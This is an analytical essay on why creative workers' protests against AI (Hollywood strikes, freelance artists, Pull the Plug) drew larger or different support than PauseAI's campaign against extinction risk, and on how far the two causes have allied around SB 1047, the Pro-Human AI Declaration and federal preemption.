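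Freelance artists are probably the best evidence that organisation matters more than the kind of harm. AI threatened their work at least as directly as it threatened screenwriters', and researchers measured falls in freelancers' income within months. They also shared a trade and a grievance, but they had no union that could call them out on strike. They produced petitions, lawsuits, a silent album and a small crowd outside Meta. Their street protest was much closer in size to PauseAI's than to the WGA's. However, freelancers also lacked a common employer to strike against, so their case doesn't isolate the effect of organisation.

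The contract talks of 2026 show that a union isn't enough either. Writers and actors still had the unions that organized the 2023 strikes, and AI had become far more capable. But both groups were short of work and still worn down by the last strike, and they settled without another. A union can stop its members from free-riding on a strike, but they still have to be able to afford the lost pay.

The same talks fit poorly with PauseAI UK's theory of growth. Miller pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they start to worry about superhuman AI. He expects more people to reach that point as the technology improves, and sees PauseAI's job as turning their worry into action. He may well be right that better AI will worry more people, but in Hollywood, three years of rapid progress in AI went along with fewer votes and no strikes.

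### Who can give in, and to what?

The studios needed the strikers' labour, and they could get it back by signing a contract. Most PauseAI supporters do no work that an AI company needs. Even a company that wanted to stop could not deliver the pause they want by itself, because its rivals would carry on. The February marchers tried to get round the problem of rivals by asking chief executives only to support a pause in principle.

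The technical experts who know how to pursue superintelligent AI do have leverage. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, estimates that there are only a few thousand of them. If a large share refused to work, they would have something close to the power of Hollywood's writers. None of the protests so far has been such a strike, but one researcher's resignation seems to have increased PauseAI UK's membership more than three years of protests did.

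Unions can also accept part of what they ask for. The writers settled for a smaller rise than they had demanded and could still reasonably call the deal a win. A partial pause is harder to accept, since a treaty that left out one leading country might achieve very little. The difference is partly a matter of choice, though, because PauseAI UK also campaigns for smaller things, such as a law making developers liable for harm. In August 2025 it published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticising Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute access to a model before release. Google did give the institute early access to a later model, but Miller shows only that this came after the letter, and the company may have had other reasons. Miller values the group's name partly because it makes the main demand hard to water down, which may be wise but leaves volunteers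 with few victories to celebrate.

Neither argument can fully explain the difference, because the campaign for a nuclear freeze faced both difficulties and still became enormous. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York in support of disarmament. They could not put pressure on the Pentagon by going on strike, and hardly any of them had been personally harmed by a nuclear weapon. But a network of churches, unions and peace groups brought them there, and Hiroshima had shown that the danger was real.

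### Was the harm of 2023 already real?

Few Hollywood writers had been hurt by AI when they went on strike in 2023. ChatGPT was five months old, and their AI demands were meant to prevent future losses. The income they had already lost was due to streaming and smaller writing staffs. Even in 2026, the studios were calling their own use of synthetic performers hypothetical. The common explanation that writers and actors mobilized because AI was already hurting them, whereas extinction is hypothetical, is therefore mostly wrong for Hollywood in 2023. The freelancers had better evidence of harm from AI itself, but they couldn't strike.

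In both cases, people were largely responding to harm they expected from AI. But a screenwriter could picture a particular studio paying a smaller fee to fix a chatbot's draft, while extinction is much harder to picture. Miller of PauseAI UK expects many people to care more about lost jobs or autonomous weapons than about extinction, because they can already see those dangers taking shape, and treats such concerns as a way to draw people in.

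For the most committed activists, though, extinction already feels near and personal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who believes AI could end humanity within two years. Rehman has put a degree on hold, volunteers for PauseAI, cries about the subject a few times a week, and helped organise the emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. Rehman hasn't lost a job or a commission to AI. But people who expect everyone they love to die soon have as strong a personal motive as any screenwriter, though there are far fewer such people.

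### Worry is common, but it isn't enough

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

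In experiments, people worried much more about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. That is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction draws concern away from people whom AI is hurting now. The results also fit the idea that doubt holds back activism about catastrophic risk. But the experiments measured what people said straight after reading a few headlines, not whether they would give up their time to protest.

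Surveys have a similar limit. Wiblin notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. People can hold that view without changing how they vote or spend their time. Research by Social Change Lab, mentioned in Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but this also measures only opinion. There seems to be no good survey that asks people whether they would protest about AI and then checks who turned up.

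Research on other causes gives some idea of what else mobilization requires. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, pooled 182 results from earlier studies. People were more likely to act, or to say they would, if they felt an injustice, believed that acting together could work, and identified with the group. Each factor had a correlation of roughly 0.35 with action, so on its own it accounts for about 12% of the differences between people.

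Screenwriters in 2023 would have scored high on all three. They thought the studios were cheating them, their union had won strikes before, and they introduced themselves as writers. Someone who worries about extinction may not feel that anybody has wronged them yet, may doubt that a march can stop a race between superpowers, and has no ready-made group to belong to. This explanation of the gap is plausible, but much of the research behind it is correlational, and spending five months on a picket line probably makes people feel more like union members. A later review by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) added moral conviction to the list, which may describe someone like Rehman better than grievance does.

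The September surge is the closest thing to a natural test. PauseAI UK's supporters had not suffered a new loss that month, and the group's demand had not changed. But people who build AI had now said publicly that it might kill everyone, and hacking stories in the news gave the public a reason to believe it. So doubt, or at least inattention, had probably been keeping many people away. However, there was no comparison group, and the warnings and the hacking stories arrived together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

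Olson's argument also fits the events of September fairly well. Tens of thousands of people signed up, which takes a minute, but about 1,000 marched two months later, which takes most of a day. Even if all the marchers had been new recruits, they would have made up no more than 5% of the people who signed up.

### A movement that preferred experts

For years, most people who worried about catastrophic risk did technical research, advised governments and sought support from prominent scientists rather than organizing mass protests. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction whose signatories included leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies. This approach quickly won attention from governments and made sense for a small field with good contacts, but it gave ordinary supporters almost nothing to do.

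Funding followed the same pattern. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have been badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group and is not a neutral source, but PauseAI's budget supports the point. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation had run on $600,000 in total since 2023, little more than twice what the Concept Art Association raised online for its lobbying campaign. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. In mid-2026 it had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event.

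PauseAI also describes a meeting with a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act on it without public support. If that is typical, activists need to persuade voters as well as officials.

It is unclear whether protests stayed small because nobody paid for them, or whether donors stayed away because they expected protests to be small. Miller gives some evidence for the first explanation. The branch's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, which Miller attributes to being too busy to do much organising, and Miller says attendance has always depended on how much work went into it. An organiser seeking donations has an interest in saying this, and a handful of protests can't prove it. But it fits the experience of freelance artists, who had plenty to be angry about but nobody whose job was to bring them all out to protest.

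## Have the two causes become allies?

Creative workers and catastrophic-risk campaigners often oppose the same companies, and each side has resources the other could use. The unions have fame, organised members and experience of winning. The risk campaigners have prominent scientists and the backing of the Future of Life Institute, which can afford national advertising.

People use the word "ally" loosely, and it can refer to four degrees of alliance. The least demanding is signing the same text. Marching together takes a day and requires tolerating other groups' messages. Sharing money or staff demands more, because a group gives up resources it could have used for its own cause. The most demanding is using one's own bargaining power, such as a strike threat or a politician's need for support, to win what the other side wants.

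### Hollywood backs a safety bill

SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent disasters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction among the "critical harms" the bill was supposed to stop. The Verge reported that it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt after training.

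Developers of those models would have had to adopt safeguards, set out how they would test for dangers, and be able to shut a model down. California's attorney general would have seen their safety plans and could have held them responsible when a model did harm or put the public in immediate danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported problems. But it fell far short of a pause, because companies could choose their own safeguards and keep building more powerful models.

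It also would not have protected an actor whose face a studio had copied. California addressed that in two other laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in September 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 prohibits contract terms that let a digital replica do a performer's work unless the contract describes the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires an estate's consent before anyone makes a replica of a dead performer.

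The union also wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, as The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reported. It was the first time SAG-AFTRA had backed an AI bill not directly related to its industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others published their own letter. They thanked Newsom for the replica laws and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." The signers included Fran Drescher, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of the union's national board. One board member, Jason Winston George, called actors "the canaries in the coal mine" and thought they were so vocal because AI had reached them early.

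The signers reminded Newsom that they had voted for him, and some had supported him when opponents tried to recall him in 2021. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Nobody threatened to strike, but well-known supporters used their political influence on a bill that offered actors no special benefit. Of all the episodes here, this one comes closest to the fourth degree of alliance.

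Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. Both objections point towards regulating AI by its use rather than its size. That is reasonable for known uses, but hard to do for a new model when nobody yet knows what it can do.

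Newsom also pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Before the veto, one anonymous source in touch with the celebrity signers told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with fanfare, though others still trusted him. The actors' success with their own bills probably made it easier for Newsom to veto the one about catastrophic risk.

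### The actors' union endorses a ban

In 2025 some entertainers backed stricter limits than those in SB 1047. Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt were among the first to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional ban on developing it. That December, Gordon-Levitt helped found the Creators Coalition on AI with other film-makers and actors, including Daniel Kwan and Natasha Lyonne. The coalition wants consent and payment for training data, protection for jobs and limits on deepfakes, and its founders said they were not rejecting AI altogether. A person can consistently support both the coalition and the ban, because the ban concerns only AI far more capable than humans. But actors who sign as individuals don't commit their unions to supporting the ban.

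SAG-AFTRA itself endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes a series of workshops that ended with a meeting in New Orleans, where unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives agreed on 33 principles. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support, the same two conditions as in the 2025 statement. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems, forbid designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and make developers liable for inadequate safety controls. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic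 harm.

SAG-AFTRA's support for a ban on superintelligence is a striking change from 2023, when the union was bargaining over scans of extras, but signing the declaration is weak evidence of what a signatory will do. The ban is one of 33 principles, and an organisation might have signed mainly for the sections on children or jobs. By December 2026, more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations had endorsed the declaration. They included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, even though SAG-AFTRA is supporting the authors and publishers who are suing Microsoft over training data.

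The declaration's principles also don't mention copyright or payment for creative work, the creators' main grievance. The preamble does warn of humans being "replaced as creators", and one principle would let people delete their personal data from training sets. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the union federation to which SAG-AFTRA belongs, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and published its own list alongside them. That list includes copyright protection and wider opportunities for collective bargaining.

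Two months later, forty organisations, including the Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors, wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the centre of AI law. Their letter, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and lost livelihoods but doesn't mention extinction. This time the Future of Life Institute supported the workers, adding its name after the others had delivered the letter. Signing late took little effort, but the institute was at least willing to support workers' demands without asking for anything about superintelligence in return.

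Money is harder to trace than signatures because campaigns rarely publish every donor. The institute has funded PauseAI, and early in 2026 it launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. The slogan would suit a writers' or actors' strike, but the campaign promotes the institute's own case for AI safety rules. Paying for an artists' lobbyist or a union organiser would be a much clearer case of shared resources.

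### One march in February, two in the autumn

The march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 brought the two causes together in person. Pull the Plug's two founders organised it with PauseAI, and other groups joined, including Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

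The joint demand, for chief executives to back a pause in principle, came from PauseAI. Some creative workers marched for this. One, a volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, wrote in the group's *March Against the Machines* (2026), "We were asking for a pause." The same account puts the crowd in the "thousands", but the other estimates are of a few hundred. Other creative workers had come about their own work. Transformer spoke to three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything."

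Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK called the march a success for two "historically opposed" camps. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher's account, estimates that half of the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down."

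By the autumn they were organising separately. PauseAI held its march of up to 1,000 people on 21 November. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led the March Against The Machines along the same route. Mills reported that hundreds took part, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Neither Mills nor Kumar's Telugu report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (2026), names PauseAI as an organiser.

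The demands had changed as well. Pull The Plug's call to march, *Let People Control AI*, demanded regulation and democratic oversight. It complained about "the theft of copyright", misinformation, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment, but did not mention extinction or a pause. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or "Other", but listed no bloc for artists.

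The evidence is too thin to call this a split. The organisers invited any group worried about AI, and at least one placard, "Stop AI before it stops us", would have suited PauseAI's march just as well. The two groups may just have planned different dates. But PauseAI UK also has a reason to stay somewhat separate. Miller writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the group concentrates on future AI because those risks are the most severe, and because it expects to grow faster that way than movements about existing harms. After the September surge, it also had enough supporters to hold a march without a partner.

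### The actors' union and the White House

Preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides US state laws, ought to have been easy for the two causes to agree on. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. SAG-AFTRA and more than 30 other creative organisations objected in the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They warned Senate leaders that the bill endangered state laws against deepfakes. It would also have stopped states from making companies disclose their training data, and artists would struggle to prove copying without that disclosure. Catastrophic-risk campaigners had just as much to lose, since SB 1047 had been a state bill and Congress had passed nothing like it.

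On 20 March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework that again called for preempting state laws. This time SAG-AFTRA welcomed it. In the statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the union "strongly" supported the framework's call for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas, which is narrower than the full endorsement the headline suggests. The union also agreed that courts should settle disputes over training without new legislation, and it wanted licensing to continue, with the right to bargain over the terms and the revenue. The quoted statement doesn't mention preemption.

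The union's two positions don't entirely contradict each other. In 2025 the creators had complained that Congress was removing state protections without first setting a federal baseline, and a federal replica law would give actors that baseline. It wouldn't help people worried about catastrophe, who would lose the chance to pass another SB 1047 in any state. Weeks after endorsing a ban on superintelligence, SAG-AFTRA therefore welcomed a plan that could make laws against catastrophic risk harder to pass. Nothing in its statement suggests that this was the aim. The union probably put protecting its members' likenesses first, as unions generally do with their members' interests.

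Not every creative union took the same position. In May, the Writers Guild of America West signed the workers' letter, which criticised the framework because it "would severely curtail states' ability to regulate AI." The AFL-CIO also signed the letter, but SAG-AFTRA did not.

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, SAG-AFTRA's delegates spoke for resolutions on global AI standards and the NO FAKES Act, the proposed federal law on replicas, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). "Global AI standards" could mean anything from labels on videos to a treaty. Perhaps more important for the alliance, the convention elected SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, a vice president of the federation's executive council. In 2024 Astin sent Newsom a detailed personal letter supporting SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and he now has a senior position in a federation whose unions represent nearly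 15 million people.

### A licence or a halt?

Many creators want to control how companies use AI and to share in the money it makes. The 2024 statement on training data objected to the "unlicensed use" of creative works (Fortune, 2024), which implies that licensed use could be acceptable. Crabtree-Ireland (2025) wrote in *Labour leaders* that labour groups wanted "to be part of guiding" innovation, not to stop it. SAG-AFTRA had recently made an agreement with Narrativ, a platform where performers can earn money by renting out replicas of their voices to advertisers.

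PauseAI's demand for a halt conflicts less than it seems to with artists' demand for consent and payment. Its proposal would stop companies from developing more powerful models, but an advertiser doesn't need a more powerful model to copy a voice. A government could pause the most advanced AI and still require consent and payment for existing AI.

The bigger problem is that neither demand does much for the other side. A pause would leave today's image generators running, so an illustrator who has lost commissions to Midjourney would not get them back. And if every AI company paid for its training data, it could still build the superintelligence that PauseAI fears. Licensing might even weaken creators' interest in a pause, because people who earn fees from training have a reason to want more of it. (Creators who want no AI in their field at all, such as those who demanded a ban on synthetic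 performers, are probably more natural allies.)

This helps to explain why no union has gone on strike for a pause. The Hollywood unions bargain mainly with film studios, most of which don't build advanced AI, although Amazon does. American labour law also restricts strikes meant to pressure companies other than the strikers' own employer. Unions can more easily give political support, as the actors did in 2024, but their influence is limited and they have urgent demands of their own. For example, Equity wrote to the British government about digital replicas nine days after PauseAI's November march.

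### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Some critics of AI think the alliance is a bad idea. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that hypothetical future risks were drawing attention away from harms already happening. Their examples included the exploitation of workers and the mass theft of data, which is close to what artists were protesting.

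A related objection is that warnings of extinction flatter AI companies by implying that their products are very powerful. After the February march, sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* of "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers" and called it the worst possible basis for a popular front. The comedian Adam Conover, a SAG-AFTRA member, has called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing".

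The evidence for the distraction argument is weak. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms. Politicians' attention might be scarcer than the public's, but California in 2024 doesn't fit the argument either. The actors got both of their replica laws while the catastrophic-risk bill failed, so if either cause crowded out the other, it was the artists'.

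The flattery argument is harder to dismiss, because talk of enormous power may well impress investors and customers even when the speaker means it as a warning. But OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they saw talk of catastrophic risk only as free advertising. A company can benefit from the talk and still want to avoid liability, which is a good reason for campaigners to spend more time on laws than on predictions.

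Conover, a comedian, reached much the same position. He dismissed the robot uprising but still urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, because the billionaires who run the industry "really are causing real risks". Lurken of Pull the Plug also thinks campaigners need not choose between present harms and less likely but very serious ones. On this view, people can disagree about what AI will do and still want enforceable limits on the same companies.

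A liability law is the most promising candidate for a shared demand. PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition to support one, which it considers the most useful AI law that Britain could realistically pass soon. Depending on how Parliament wrote it, the law might cover the theft of a performer's voice as well as a cyberattack. Creators would then have a reason of their own to join, which they don't have with a pause.
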